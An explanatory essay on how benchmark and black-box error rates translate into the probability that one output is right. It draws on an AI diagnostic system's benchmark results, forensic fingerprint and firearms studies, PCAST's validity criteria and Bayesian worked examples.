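# From benchmark error rates to trust in a single high-stakes model output

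## What is the difference between trusting a model and trusting one output?

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, an experimental Microsoft diagnostic system. Given a few lines about a patient, the system asks for more of the history, orders tests and then gives one diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), and 80% of a separate set of more typical emergency cases. Physicians scored 36% on the hard cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. They scored 47% on the emergency cases.

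These figures come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of test cases with known answers that researchers use to measure how often a model is right. Trusting a model means expecting it to do well over many cases, and a benchmark score is good evidence for that. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool will run it on thousands of patients and cares about its overall accuracy, so it can use the score more or less as it stands, provided its patients resemble the test cases, which is a big assumption. Trusting one output means accepting a particular answer and acting on it, as a doctor does when starting treatment based on MAI-DxO's diagnosis. The doctor wants to know how likely that diagnosis is to be right, and whether either figure, 83% or 80%, is that probability.

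The probability that this output is right, given everything known about the case, would be 83% if the doctor knew only that the case was drawn at random from cases like those 304. But doctors also know the patient's age and history, can see which tests MAI-DxO ordered and skipped, and have some idea how common the proposed disease is. With this information, the probability may be well above or well below the benchmark average.

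*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025 preprint) describes a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The same model inside MAI-DxO asked early on about hand sanitizer, confirmed the poisoning with a targeted test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Over all 304 cases, o3 scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% inside MAI-DxO, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who knew only those two averages could not have predicted that the set-ups would reach different diagnoses for this patient.

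A model's score also depends on what counts as correct. *SDBench*, the benchmark's public page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes two further language models that run the test. A "gatekeeper" holds the full case file and releases a finding only on request, and a "judge" grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. Under the preprint's grading rules, a 4 means the core disease is right but some secondary detail is missing, and treatment would hardly change. A 3 means the answer has a major mistake, such as the wrong cause or site of the disease, and a 1 means it would probably lead to harmful care. The headline score counts both 3s and 1s as wrong, so a patient who hears "83%" cannot tell how many of the other 17% of answers would probably have led to harmful care.

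The grading looks sound. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses for the preprint, they disagreed with the judge on five, and in four they thought the judge was too strict. The choice of cases is a bigger worry. The journal picks its cases for difficulty and teaching value, and none of the patients in the preprint's set was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they therefore could not measure how often the system finds a disease in someone who has none. The cases in the *Science* paper come from a large database of emergency room admissions and are closer to ordinary practice, though still simulated. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that the researchers will next try the system in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital.

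### Counting errors

An error rate is the share of test cases that a model or a human examiner got wrong. It means little unless we know which cases were tested and which kind of error was counted. For example, suppose a model reports whether each of 1,000 scans shows a tumour. The counts below are invented.

| | Tumour present | No tumour | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a tumour | 180 | 40 | 220 |
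| Model reports no tumour | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| All scans | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model got 60 of the 1,000 scans wrong, missing 20 tumours and reporting 40 that were not there, so its overall error rate on these scans is 6%. Its sensitivity, the share of real tumours that it reported, is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Its false positive probability, the probability that it reports a tumour when there is none, is 40 out of 800 healthy scans, or 5%. The base rate, the share of cases that have the condition, is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

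The overall error rate depends heavily on the base rate. If the same model reads 800 scans with tumours and 200 without, at the same sensitivity and false positive probability, it will miss 80 tumours and raise 10 false alarms, for an error rate of 9%. A program that always reports "no tumour" would be right on 80% of the scans in the table, but it would be useless.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report supports a claim. It is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the model reports a tumour in 90% of the scans that have one and in 5% of the scans that do not, so a report of a tumour has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. The probability that the patient has a tumour depends on both this ratio and the base rate, and can be calculated with Bayes' theorem.

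### What forensic examiners do, and how researchers test them

Forensic science has had the doctor's problem for much longer. A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged and partial mark that a finger leaves at a crime scene, with a clean print from a known person. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) lists four steps in the standard procedure: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The examiner checks whether the latent print holds enough detail to use, compares it with the known print, and reaches a conclusion. A second examiner then checks the work. A firearms examiner does something similar with bullets and cartridge cases. Manufacture, use and upkeep leave fine irregularities in a gun's metal, which scratch or stamp the ammunition. The examiner compares the marks on a cartridge case from the scene with the marks on one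 fired from the suspect's gun.

Fingerprint and firearms examiners normally reach one of three conclusions. An identification is a conclusion that the two items came from the same finger or the same gun. The opposite conclusion is called exclusion in fingerprint work and elimination in firearms work. An examiner who finds too little agreement for an identification and too little disagreement for an exclusion or elimination reports "inconclusive", which is a form of abstention, or declining to answer. Even the concept of exclusion varies from agency to agency, according to *Factors associated with latent fingerprint exclusion determinations* (2017), a paper from the FBI Laboratory.

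No rule fixes how much similarity is enough, so the examiner has to judge. This makes it hard to test the method by inspecting its parts, as one can with a chemical assay, so researchers test it by its results. In a black-box study, they give many examiners samples whose true origin the researchers know, ignore how the examiners reach their conclusions, and count the errors. The best-known example is the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study, with 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* says it had "an immediate and lasting impact in the courts". *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) recounts how researchers have since run studies of the same design in other fields, including firearms and handwriting.

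The samples need known answers because casework does not supply them. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, a figure reached by dividing the one mistake the Bureau knew of over 11 years by the 11 million identifications it made in that time. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the council of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama, points out that this calculation wrongly assumes every mistake was discovered. It is easy to make the same false assumption about AI systems in use, since a hospital that has heard of three wrong diagnoses in a year does not know how many there were.

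A proficiency test has a narrower purpose than a black-box study: it checks whether a particular examiner or laboratory can apply a method correctly. PCAST notes that such tests should not be used to estimate how often the method itself fails. An AI benchmark resembles both. Like a black-box study, it counts errors over many cases without examining the reasoning. But like a proficiency test, it tests a particular party, the same model that will later produce the output in question. The forensic equivalent would be a black-box study in which the examiner who later testifies had personally judged all 744 pairs.

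### PCAST's two kinds of validity

The distinction between trusting a model and trusting an output closely resembles one in American evidence law. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that an expert's testimony rest on reliable principles and methods, and separately that the expert has reliably applied them to the facts of the case. PCAST defined a scientific counterpart to each condition.

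Foundational validity corresponds to the condition on methods. It requires empirical studies to show that a method is "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate, at levels that have been measured" and that suit the intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result from the same samples with a known probability, and reproducible if different examiners do. It is accurate if examiners reach the correct answer with known probabilities, both when two samples share a source and when they do not. A method that meets these requirements can "in principle" be reliable.

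Validity as applied means that the examiner reliably applied the method. Under PCAST's criteria, the examiner must have shown in tests that they can apply the method, and must have applied it properly this time. Others can judge whether they did only if they can see the procedures, results and laboratory notes. The examiner's claims about how strong a match is as evidence must also not go beyond the evidence. This includes reporting the false positive probability and sensitivity found in the studies, and showing that the samples in those studies are relevant to the case.

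Much of the evidence for validity as applied therefore comes from other cases. An examiner's test results and the error rates from the studies are both track records. Only the review of the notes and the check on whether the study samples resemble this one concern the print being examined. For a language model, a track record is easy to supply, but evidence about a particular output is not, since a model leaves no laboratory notes in the ordinary sense. Whether its written reasoning can stand in for them is an open question.

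### How far the comparison goes

People who use AI can learn from forensic science, which has argued in public, with data, about how to get from an error rate to trust in a single result, under pressure from courts that must rule on one report at a time. For decades examiners testified that they were "100 percent certain" or that their error rate was zero. Then DNA analysis gave outsiders a way to check. In 2002 the FBI used it to re-examine hair comparisons from its own criminal cases, and found that 11% of the hairs its scientists had matched under the microscope came from different people. Black-box studies followed, along with disputes over what they mean for a single case, including disputes over PCAST's own verdicts. Working groups are still addressing the practical questions. NIST's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) recommends how to use one such study in casework,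 training and testimony. The disputes also continue. Undark (2026) reported that a journal had opened an investigation into a 2025 paper on firearms examiners' errors after critics raised concerns about it. One expert quoted in the Undark article objected that comparing national blind tests with tests inside one laboratory "is comparing apples to oranges".

The comparison is limited, partly because testing a model costs much less than testing people. In their 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues put the price of running the model at about 15 cents a case, or less than $50 for all 304. The 21 physicians in the same study produced 764 diagnoses at nearly 12 minutes each, about 150 hours of skilled work. Researchers can also run a model on the same case a hundred times, or change one detail and run it again, which would be impractical with a fingerprint examiner. But realistic cases with independently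 established answers remain expensive, even when running the model is cheap.

Examiners differ from one another, which is why PCAST wanted each of them tested. The physicians in the preprint also varied, averaging 20% while the best reached 41%. A model has the advantage that one round of testing covers every copy of the same version in the same set-up. But the copies also share any weakness, which then appears in every hospital at once, so a second copy is a poor substitute for the second examiner who verifies a fingerprint. MAI-DxO's "panel of doctors" is one language model in five roles, so the role that looks for contrary evidence has the same training as the role it is supposed to correct.

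A model's errors overlap only partly between runs, because its answers vary. When the Microsoft team ran several of these panels in parallel and had another panel choose the final diagnosis, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 85.5%. Some of that gain may have come from extra tests the panels ordered, since the cost per case rose by about half. The other 14.5% of cases still ended in a wrong diagnosis after several runs of the same model and a final review by that model.

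## If the error rate is known, how likely is this output to be right?

Suppose researchers have measured a source's error rates exactly, and nobody doubts that they apply to the case at hand. Neither assumption is realistic, but one problem would remain even if both were true. A judge who knows an examiner's error rates and hears the examiner report a match still cannot work out how likely the match is to be real. The forensic scientist Alex Biedermann (2025) explains why in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, and his argument covers machines as well as human experts.

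In Biedermann's worked example, a source compares two items, such as a fingermark and a suspect's print, and reports that their features correspond. If the features do correspond, the source reports this with probability 0.9, which Biedermann calls the hit probability (also known as sensitivity). If they do not, the source still reports a correspondence with probability 0.05, the false positive probability.

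Bayes' theorem also requires a prior probability, which here is the probability before the report that the features correspond. Suppose the other evidence gives a 10% probability that the two items come from the same source, in which case their features certainly correspond. There is then a 90% probability that they come from different sources, in which case there is a 1% probability that their features correspond by coincidence. The prior is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

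Write F for the fact that the features correspond, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then:

P(F | report) = P(report | F) × P(F) / [P(report | F) × P(F) + P(report | not F) × P(not F)]

= (0.9 × 0.109) / (0.9 × 0.109 + 0.05 × 0.891) = 0.0981 / 0.14265 ≈ 0.688

The numerator is the probability that the features correspond and the source reports that they do. The denominator adds to this the probability that they do not correspond but the source reports that they do. Dividing the two shows that about 69% of positive reports are true.

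In 100,000 such comparisons, the features correspond in 10,900, and the source reports 9,810 of these. It also reports a correspondence in 4,455 of the other 89,100, where there is none. That makes 14,265 positive reports, of which 9,810, or 69%, are true. But 810 of the true reports are misleading, because they concern items with different origins whose features happen to agree. Only 9,000 of the 14,265 reports, or 63%, concern items with the same origin, and this is the figure a jury cares about.

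### Two fallacies

In the example above, the source detects 90% of real correspondences and has a 5% false positive probability, but its report is only 69% likely to be right. Someone who infers from the detection rate that the report is 90% likely to be right commits what Biedermann calls the accuracy fallacy. This confuses the probability of the report given the fact with the probability of the fact given the report. In 2003, William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken described a closely related mistake, the false positive fallacy, in work on DNA evidence. Someone who makes this mistake concludes from the 5% false positive probability that the report is 95% likely to be true.

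Both fallacies can also understate the probability that a report is right. If the other evidence had already made a correspondence 90% probable, the same report would have raised that probability to 99.4%, which is higher than the figure either fallacy would have given.

In *United States v. Chester*, a 2016 case involving firearms evidence, a federal court in Illinois put the false positive rate at roughly 2%. A footnote defined this rate as the likelihood that an expert's testimony that two bullets came from the same gun "is in fact incorrect". The evidence scholar David Kaye rebutted this definition in For-Sci-Law's *The False-Positive Fallacy in the First Opinion to Discuss the PCAST Report* (2016). Kaye imagined a study with 500 pairs of bullets from the same gun and 500 from different guns. The examiners report a match in 10 of the different-gun pairs, a false positive probability of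 2%, and in 150 of the same-gun pairs. Of the 160 reported matches, 10 are wrong, or 6.25%. With 100 same-gun pairs and 1,000 different-gun pairs, and both rates unchanged, 20 of the 50 reported matches are wrong, or 40%.

The court also considered only the false positive rate, when it needed the rate at which examiners report a match for same-gun pairs as well. Examiners who reported a match in 2% of different-gun pairs and 2% of same-gun pairs would have a low false positive rate, but their matches would be worthless as evidence because they would be equally likely either way. Real examiners did much better in the Ames study, which the court cited. Those who reached a conclusion reported a match for 98.0% of same-gun pairs and 1.52% of different-gun pairs. Kaye divides the first figure by the second to get a likelihood ratio of about 64.

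Bayes' theorem has a simpler form for such ratios. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and a report multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The University of Dundee's forensic primer *Base rates and error rates* likewise uses base rates to express the prior odds and error rates to inform the likelihood ratio. With a likelihood ratio of 64, a reported match is 98.5% likely to be right if the prior odds are even, but 39% likely if they are 1 to 100.

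### When a true match could be a coincidence

DNA evidence can mislead because someone else may have the same DNA profile as the person who left the sample, or because the laboratory may report a match between profiles that differ. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken derived a likelihood ratio that accounts for both possibilities, and Biedermann uses it as his first model of a source's reliability.

Let γ (gamma) be the rarity of the features, meaning the probability that they correspond when the two items come from different sources. Let fpp be the false positive probability. Assume that when the items come from the same source, their features always correspond and the laboratory always reports it, so the probability of a reported match is 1.

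If the items come from different sources, a match report can still arise in two ways. With probability γ the features correspond by coincidence, and the laboratory correctly reports that they do. With probability 1 − γ they do not correspond, and the laboratory then wrongly reports a match with probability fpp. Adding the two gives γ + fpp(1 − γ). Dividing the same-source probability, 1, by this sum gives the likelihood ratio:

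likelihood ratio = 1 / (γ + fpp(1 − γ))

If one person in a billion shares a profile and the laboratory's false positive probability is one in a thousand, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is 0.000000001 plus almost exactly 0.001, so the ratio is about 1,000. An expert who reports only the one-in-a-billion figure overstates the strength of the evidence by a factor of about a million. The table gives the likelihood ratio for other combinations.

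| Rarity of the features (γ) | fpp = 0 | fpp = 1 in 10,000 | fpp = 1 in 1,000 | fpp = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99 | 91 | 50 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 999 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Coincidence is the main danger when the features are common, but when they are very rare, nearly all the doubt comes from laboratory error. A laboratory that moves from one-in-a-billion to one-in-a-trillion profiles therefore gains almost nothing, whereas halving its false positive probability doubles the value of its evidence. Laboratory error matters most when there is little other evidence. If the police found the suspect by searching a database, and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 only brings the odds to even, while a ratio of a billion would bring them to a million to one.

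The formula also applies to AI. Suppose a language model flags a 40-word passage in a student's essay as copied from a published book. Two people would hardly ever write the same 40 words independently, so γ is tiny. But if the model falsely flags such a match in one of every thousand essays without copied text, a flag multiplies the odds of copying by at most about 1,000, however long and distinctive the passage is.

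Black-box studies do not separate coincidence from error, and they yield a single likelihood ratio for identifications in general. Biedermann objects that this ratio gives the same value to an identification based on very distinctive features as to one based on common features. It also misrepresents examiners who are better or worse than average.

### When reliability is itself uncertain

The first model requires a number for the false positive probability, but often nobody has measured it, and the recipient can only judge how trustworthy the source is overall. For these cases, Biedermann adapts a second model from *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, in which the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002) studied how far test results from imperfect instruments can support a hypothesis.

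In this model, the source is either a truth-teller or a randomiser. A truth-teller reports a correspondence if and only if there is one. A randomiser reports a correspondence with probability α, whatever the facts. The recipient does not know which it is, and assigns probability r to the source being a truth-teller.

A source of this kind reports a real correspondence with probability r + α(1 − r): either it is a truth-teller, or it is a randomiser that happens to give the right report. It reports a correspondence that does not exist with probability α(1 − r), since only a randomiser would do that. Combining these with the rarity of the features, as before, gives the likelihood ratio for the claim that the two items come from the same source:

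likelihood ratio = (r + α(1 − r)) / (γr + α(1 − r))

If r is 1, the ratio is 1/γ, the full value of the features. If r is 0, the ratio is 1 and the report is worthless. Between these extremes, the ratio also depends heavily on α. If one person in 20 shares the features, the ratio cannot exceed 20. With r at 0.9, it is 6.9 if a randomiser always reports a match, 16.5 if it does so one time in ten, and almost 20 if it does so one time in a thousand. The ratio rises because a randomiser that seldom reports matches is unlikely to have produced this one. But α is hard to estimate, and Biedermann doubts that anyone could think of an experiment to measure it.

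The two formulas are identical when α = 1 and r = 1 − fpp. A randomiser then always reports a match, so the source never misses a real match, as the first formula assumes. The source reports a false match with probability 1 − r, which equals fpp. If we extend the first model to allow missed matches, it gives the same likelihood ratio as the second model for any single report when its hit probability is r + α(1 − r) and its false positive probability is α(1 − r).

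The models do differ when the same source reports twice. If r is 0.95 and α is 1, the false positive probability is 5%, and one positive report has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the claim that the features correspond. If the source's errors are independent from one report to the next, a second positive report raises the ratio to 400. If the source is a truth-teller or a randomiser throughout, the ratio stays at 20, because a randomiser that always reports a match would have reported it both times. Someone who runs a language model again and gets the same answer has to judge which assumption is closer to the truth. If the first answer came from a gap in the model's training, the second probably did too.

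### Screening for a rare fault

Base rates matter most when an AI system searches for something rare. In an invented example, an airline uses a system to check photographs of engine parts for cracks. The system has the same rates as Biedermann's source, flagging 90% of cracked parts and 5% of sound ones, and those rates hold in both settings where the airline uses it. In routine inspection, 1 part in 1,000 has a crack. Among parts from engines that have been vibrating strangely, 1 in 5 does.

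| Per 100,000 parts | Routine inspection | Vibrating engines |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked parts | 100 | 20,000 |
| Cracked parts flagged | 90 | 18,000 |
| Sound parts flagged | 4,995 | 4,000 |
| Probability that a flag is right | 1.8% | 81.8% |
| Probability that a "no crack" report is right | 99.99% | 97.4% |
| Overall error rate | 5.0% | 6.0% |

A mechanic should be fairly confident that a flagged part from a vibrating engine is cracked, but should expect a flag in routine inspection to be a false alarm. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 18 in both settings, and the overall error rate is slightly higher for the vibrating engines, although flags are far more trustworthy there. Within each setting, the probability that an output is right also depends on whether the system flagged the part or cleared it. In routine inspection, the system is almost always right when it clears a part and almost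 always wrong when it flags one.

A more accurate system helps less than one might expect. *The Other Side of Bayes* (Shaywitz, 2026) considers a medical test that detects 99% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, screening 10,000 people produces about 110 positive results, of which only about 10 are from people who are ill. For 90% of the crack detector's flags to be correct in routine inspection, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

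The airline could instead photograph each flagged part again. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, models whether repeating a medical screening test can overcome a low base rate. For the crack detector, two independent flags would raise the probability of a crack to 24%, and three would raise it to 85%. But if a scratch that looks like a crack caused the first flag, it will probably cause the others, and three flags will then be little better evidence than one.

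When a system gives open-ended answers, the calculation takes the same form but needs more numbers. To judge one of MAI-DxO's diagnoses, a doctor would need to know how often the system names that disease in patients who have it, how often it names it in patients who have something else, and how common the disease is among patients like this one. The benchmark score doesn't provide any of these. If the estimate of how common the disease is already reflects the patient's history, and MAI-DxO also used that history, the first two rates must be for patients with similar histories, or the doctor will count the same evidence twice.

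### Can more testing settle it?

Biedermann concludes that empirical testing is necessary but cannot by itself establish how accurate an individual report is. If testing means measuring error rates, he is right, because the probability that a report is true also depends on the prior. With a hit probability of 0.9 and a false positive probability of 0.05, the probability that a positive report is true can range from near 0 to near 1, depending on that prior. More black-box studies would measure the two rates more precisely but would not supply the prior. *Informing the Daubert 'Known Error Rate' Criterion for DNA Evidence* (2023), a paper on DNA-matching software, similarly holds that the only correct approach is to combine the likelihood ratio with the prior odds.

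His claim is weaker if testing includes every way of collecting data, because base rates are empirical too. The airline could cut open a random sample of flagged parts and count the cracks, which would directly measure the share of flags that are correct, without Bayes' theorem. A court cannot do this, because nobody can count how often a suspect with the same history, alibi and witnesses turns out to have left the fingerprint. So the claim applies much better to a criminal trial than to an inspection line, and most uses of AI fall between the two. A hospital, for example, can follow up the patients its system has diagnosed, but it may have seen only a few with a given rare disease.

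Testing can also make the prior less important. If the crack detector's false positive probability were one in a million and its hit probability stayed the same, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 900,000. Anyone who started with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 would then be at least about 99.9% sure of a crack, so people with very different priors would practically agree. But demonstrating such a low rate would take an enormous number of tests.

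### The frequentist reply

Bayes' theorem follows from rules of probability that nearly all statisticians accept. Biedermann also treats probability as a person's degree of belief, and a measured rate as a summary of data that can inform that belief but cannot replace it. On this view, the accuracy of an individual report depends partly on what its recipient believes about the rest of the case, which is why he calls that accuracy "an empirically inaccessible concept". The theorem does not imply this view, and someone who treated every number in the example as a frequency would get the same 69%.

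Frequentists think of probabilities as frequencies over many repetitions, and some philosophers have accused them of ignoring base rates. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, argues that this misreads them. In his example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it is wrong for 5% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. If a person picked at random tests positive, the probability that they have the disease is about 1.9%. A frequentist will calculate this with Bayes' theorem, because the base rate is a known frequency and the person is a random draw. Frequentists reserve significance tests for questions where no such frequency exists, such as whether a scientific theory is true. Dethier traces this distinction back to Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of the frequentist approach.

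The disagreement begins when we apply the group's rate to a particular individual. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, a leading defender of frequentist methods, calls one version of this step the "fallacy of probabilistic instantiation" in *Abandon Statistical Significance and Bayesian Epistemology* (Error Statistics, 2024). Suppose we pick Jill at random from a population in which 1 person in 1,000 has a disease. For Mayo, the 1 in 1,000 describes the process of picking people, and it does not follow that Jill's own probability of having the disease is 1 in 1,000. Mayo does not rule out giving Jill a probability, but thinks it would require knowing about her genes, environment and other background factors, and deciding which group she belongs in.

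*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a condition that lets someone who treats probability as belief apply a group frequency to an individual. The condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering any sequence of outcomes doesn't change the probability you assign to it. Bruno de Finetti proved that if you regard an endless series of cases this way, you must expect the frequency to settle at some value. If you learned that value and nothing else, it would become your probability for each case. The cases can differ, as long as you have no information that tells them apart. A teacher who knows nothing about the students in a class can use the class's failure rate for any one of them, but not for Karl after learning that he is particularly bright. Similarly, the airline's mechanic can reasonably use 1.8% for a flagged part until a closer look reveals a scratch or the service record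 shows a hard landing.

The issue becomes more serious when the cases are people. Dethier adapts an example from Mayo in which Isaac, a student from a deprived town, passes a test of readiness for college. The test has the same 5% error rates, and only 1 resident in 1,000 is ready. If we use the town's rate as the prior, passing raises Isaac's probability of being ready from 0.1% to only 1.9%, so a college that relied on that figure would reject him whether he passed or failed. In the United States, a person's address is often a good proxy for race. A Bayesian can reply that the college need not adopt the town's rate as its prior for Isaac, especially if it has his school record. Dethier finds the example troubling for Bayesians who would use the town's rate, but doubts it will convert committed Bayesians.

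Mayo also argues that a report can be good evidence even when it is probably wrong, and Bayesians can largely accept this. Suppose a test detects every case of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of disease is only about 9%. But a positive result is 100 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it. If doctors refused to count a positive result as evidence unless the disease was then highly probable, this test could never give them evidence of the disease, even in patients who had it. In the airline's routine inspection, 98% of the flags are false alarms, but mechanics would find 90 of the 100 cracks by checking only the flagged parts, about 5% of the total.

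## How well can testing establish an error rate?

Bayes' theorem turns error rates into the probability that a report is right, but someone has to measure the rates first. Researchers use black-box studies to measure them for methods that depend on human judgement. The results depend on who takes part, which samples they see and how many comparisons they make. Nobody knows exactly how closely any of these resembles casework.

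### What the fingerprint studies found

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a black-box study by the FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research organisation. The researchers paired 356 latent prints from 21 people with clean prints, making 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs hard, they searched an FBI database of 580 million fingers for prints that resembled the latents. The 169 examiners, most of them volunteers, each judged about 100 pairs and knew they were being tested. On different-finger pairs where they considered the latent good enough for an identification, they made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the same-finger pairs, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once.

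No two examiners made the same false identification. But four of the five latents involved came from galvanized metal, compared with only 18% of the latents in different-finger pairs. The chemical treatment used on that surface often swaps light and dark ridges. A laboratory that handles a lot of galvanized metal may have an error rate above 0.1%, but six errors are too few to tell how much higher.

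The National Institute of Justice article on the study describes the 0.1% as one mistake in every 1,000 reported matches. This is the false positive fallacy again, since the 0.1% is a share of the different-finger comparisons. Of the matches examiners reported, 0.2% were wrong, and that share would have been higher if fewer of the pairs had come from the same finger.

PCAST calculated a higher rate from the same six errors. It excluded 455 inconclusive answers, because a defendant normally faces a definite conclusion, and got 6 in 3,628, or 0.17%. It then recommended giving jurors the upper 95% confidence bound instead of this estimate. The bound, 0.33% or 1 in 306, is the highest true rate at which a study would still have a 5% chance of finding six or fewer errors.

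The other study that PCAST accepted as properly designed came from the Miami-Dade police. In *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) gave 109 examiners 80 latent prints to compare with prints from ten known people. The examiners made 42 false identifications, even though the different-source comparisons should have been easier because the researchers did not use a database to find lookalikes.

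| Study | Examiners | False identifications among conclusive different-source comparisons | Rate | PCAST's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis, 2011 | 169 | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 109 | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 109 | 7 of 960 | 0.7% | 1 in 73 |

In 35 of the 42 cases the examiner seemed to have made a clerical error, but Pacheco and colleagues could not be certain. PCAST refused to remove these errors after the fact. This was sensible, because researchers could lower any error rate by reclassifying mistakes afterwards, and a clerical error can lead to a conviction just as a misjudged print can. But the 4.2% is a poor guide to how often examiners misjudge prints, since most of the errors may have been clerical, and clerical errors may be more or less common on a test form than in casework.

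The law professor Brandon Garrett then wrote in the *Washington Post* of a "1 in 18 error rate for fingerprint comparison". David Kaye's *On a "Ridiculous" Estimate of an "Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons"* (2016) objected that Garrett had presented the upper bound from the weaker study as the estimate. Kaye also criticized PCAST's advice to give jurors both studies' upper bounds as if the studies were equally good. But he conceded that the bounds allow only for sampling error, which is due to chance in which comparisons a study included, and that extrapolating from experiments to practice is a larger source of uncertainty.

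Kaye expected a second examiner's check to catch most false identifications, and the Miami-Dade results partly support this. Pacheco and colleagues sent 17 of the study's 42 false identifications to other examiners, none of whom made the same identification. However, when examiners were given their own false identifications again, they repeated them about 31% of the time.

### When one examiner makes most of the errors

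The FBI and Noblis repeated their study in 2022, partly because the database had grown. According to Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), a search now covered 1.28 billion fingers and might therefore find closer lookalikes, making false identifications more likely. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14,224 responses from 156 examiners and found no sign that false identifications had increased. Examiners gave a false identification in 0.2% of their responses to different-finger pairs, and one participant made most of these errors.

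The 0.2% average describes neither the one participant nor the other 155 examiners. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) counts 11,394 responses to different-finger pairs. A rate that rounds to 0.2% therefore means between 18 and 28 false identifications, so the one participant made at least 10. Each participant was supposed to judge 80 different-finger pairs, which puts that participant's error rate at no less than about one in eight. The other 155 examiners made at most 13 false identifications in about 11,300 responses, or roughly 0.1%.

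The average is also less certain than the number of responses suggests, because it depends on how common such examiners are, and the study found only one among its 156 participants. Even if the participants were a random sample, that result would be compatible with anything from about 1 such examiner in 3,000 to 3 in 100. The overall error rate would be about 0.1% at the low end and nearly 0.5% at the high end. If this one person had not taken part, the published figure would have been about half as large.

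A court can ask how the examiner in the case has done on tests instead of relying on the average. An examiner who wrongly matches one in eight lookalike pairs would have less than a 2% chance of judging 30 of them without a mistake, so a fairly short proficiency test would usually expose the problem. But it would take thousands of comparisons to tell an examiner with a 0.1% error rate from one with a 0.2% rate.

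### The dispute over firearms studies

Studies of firearms examiners have drawn harsher criticism. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 of them and concluded that none can establish the field's scientific validity and that examiners' error rates "remain unknown".

They object first to the choice of examiners and guns. The examiners are volunteers, and in a large study by the FBI and Ames Laboratory they differed from examiners in general in ways that may have lowered the error rate. The guns are no more representative. None of the researchers first established which guns and ammunition criminals use and then sampled from those, and none reported testing damaged or corroded guns. Nor did any of them calculate in advance how many guns and examiners they would need.

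Missing answers can also bias a measured error rate. In the FBI and Ames study, more than 30% of the data was missing because examiners dropped out or skipped items. This would not matter if the missing answers would have been as accurate as the rest, but examiners may skip the comparisons they find hardest. As a hypothetical example, if examiners made false identifications in 1% of the answers they returned but would have done so in 5% of the missing 30%, the true rate would be 2.2%. Cuellar and colleagues also object to how the studies score "inconclusive" answers.

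The FBI and Ames researchers reported a false positive rate of 0.93% for cartridge cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.548% to 1.57%. The thousands of comparisons behind that estimate involved only 37 guns, and some guns leave more misleading marks than others. For 27 Beretta pistols of one model, examiners correctly ruled out a match in 26% to 86% of different-gun comparisons, depending on the pistol. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that an interval that allowed for these differences between guns would include rates of 18% and more.

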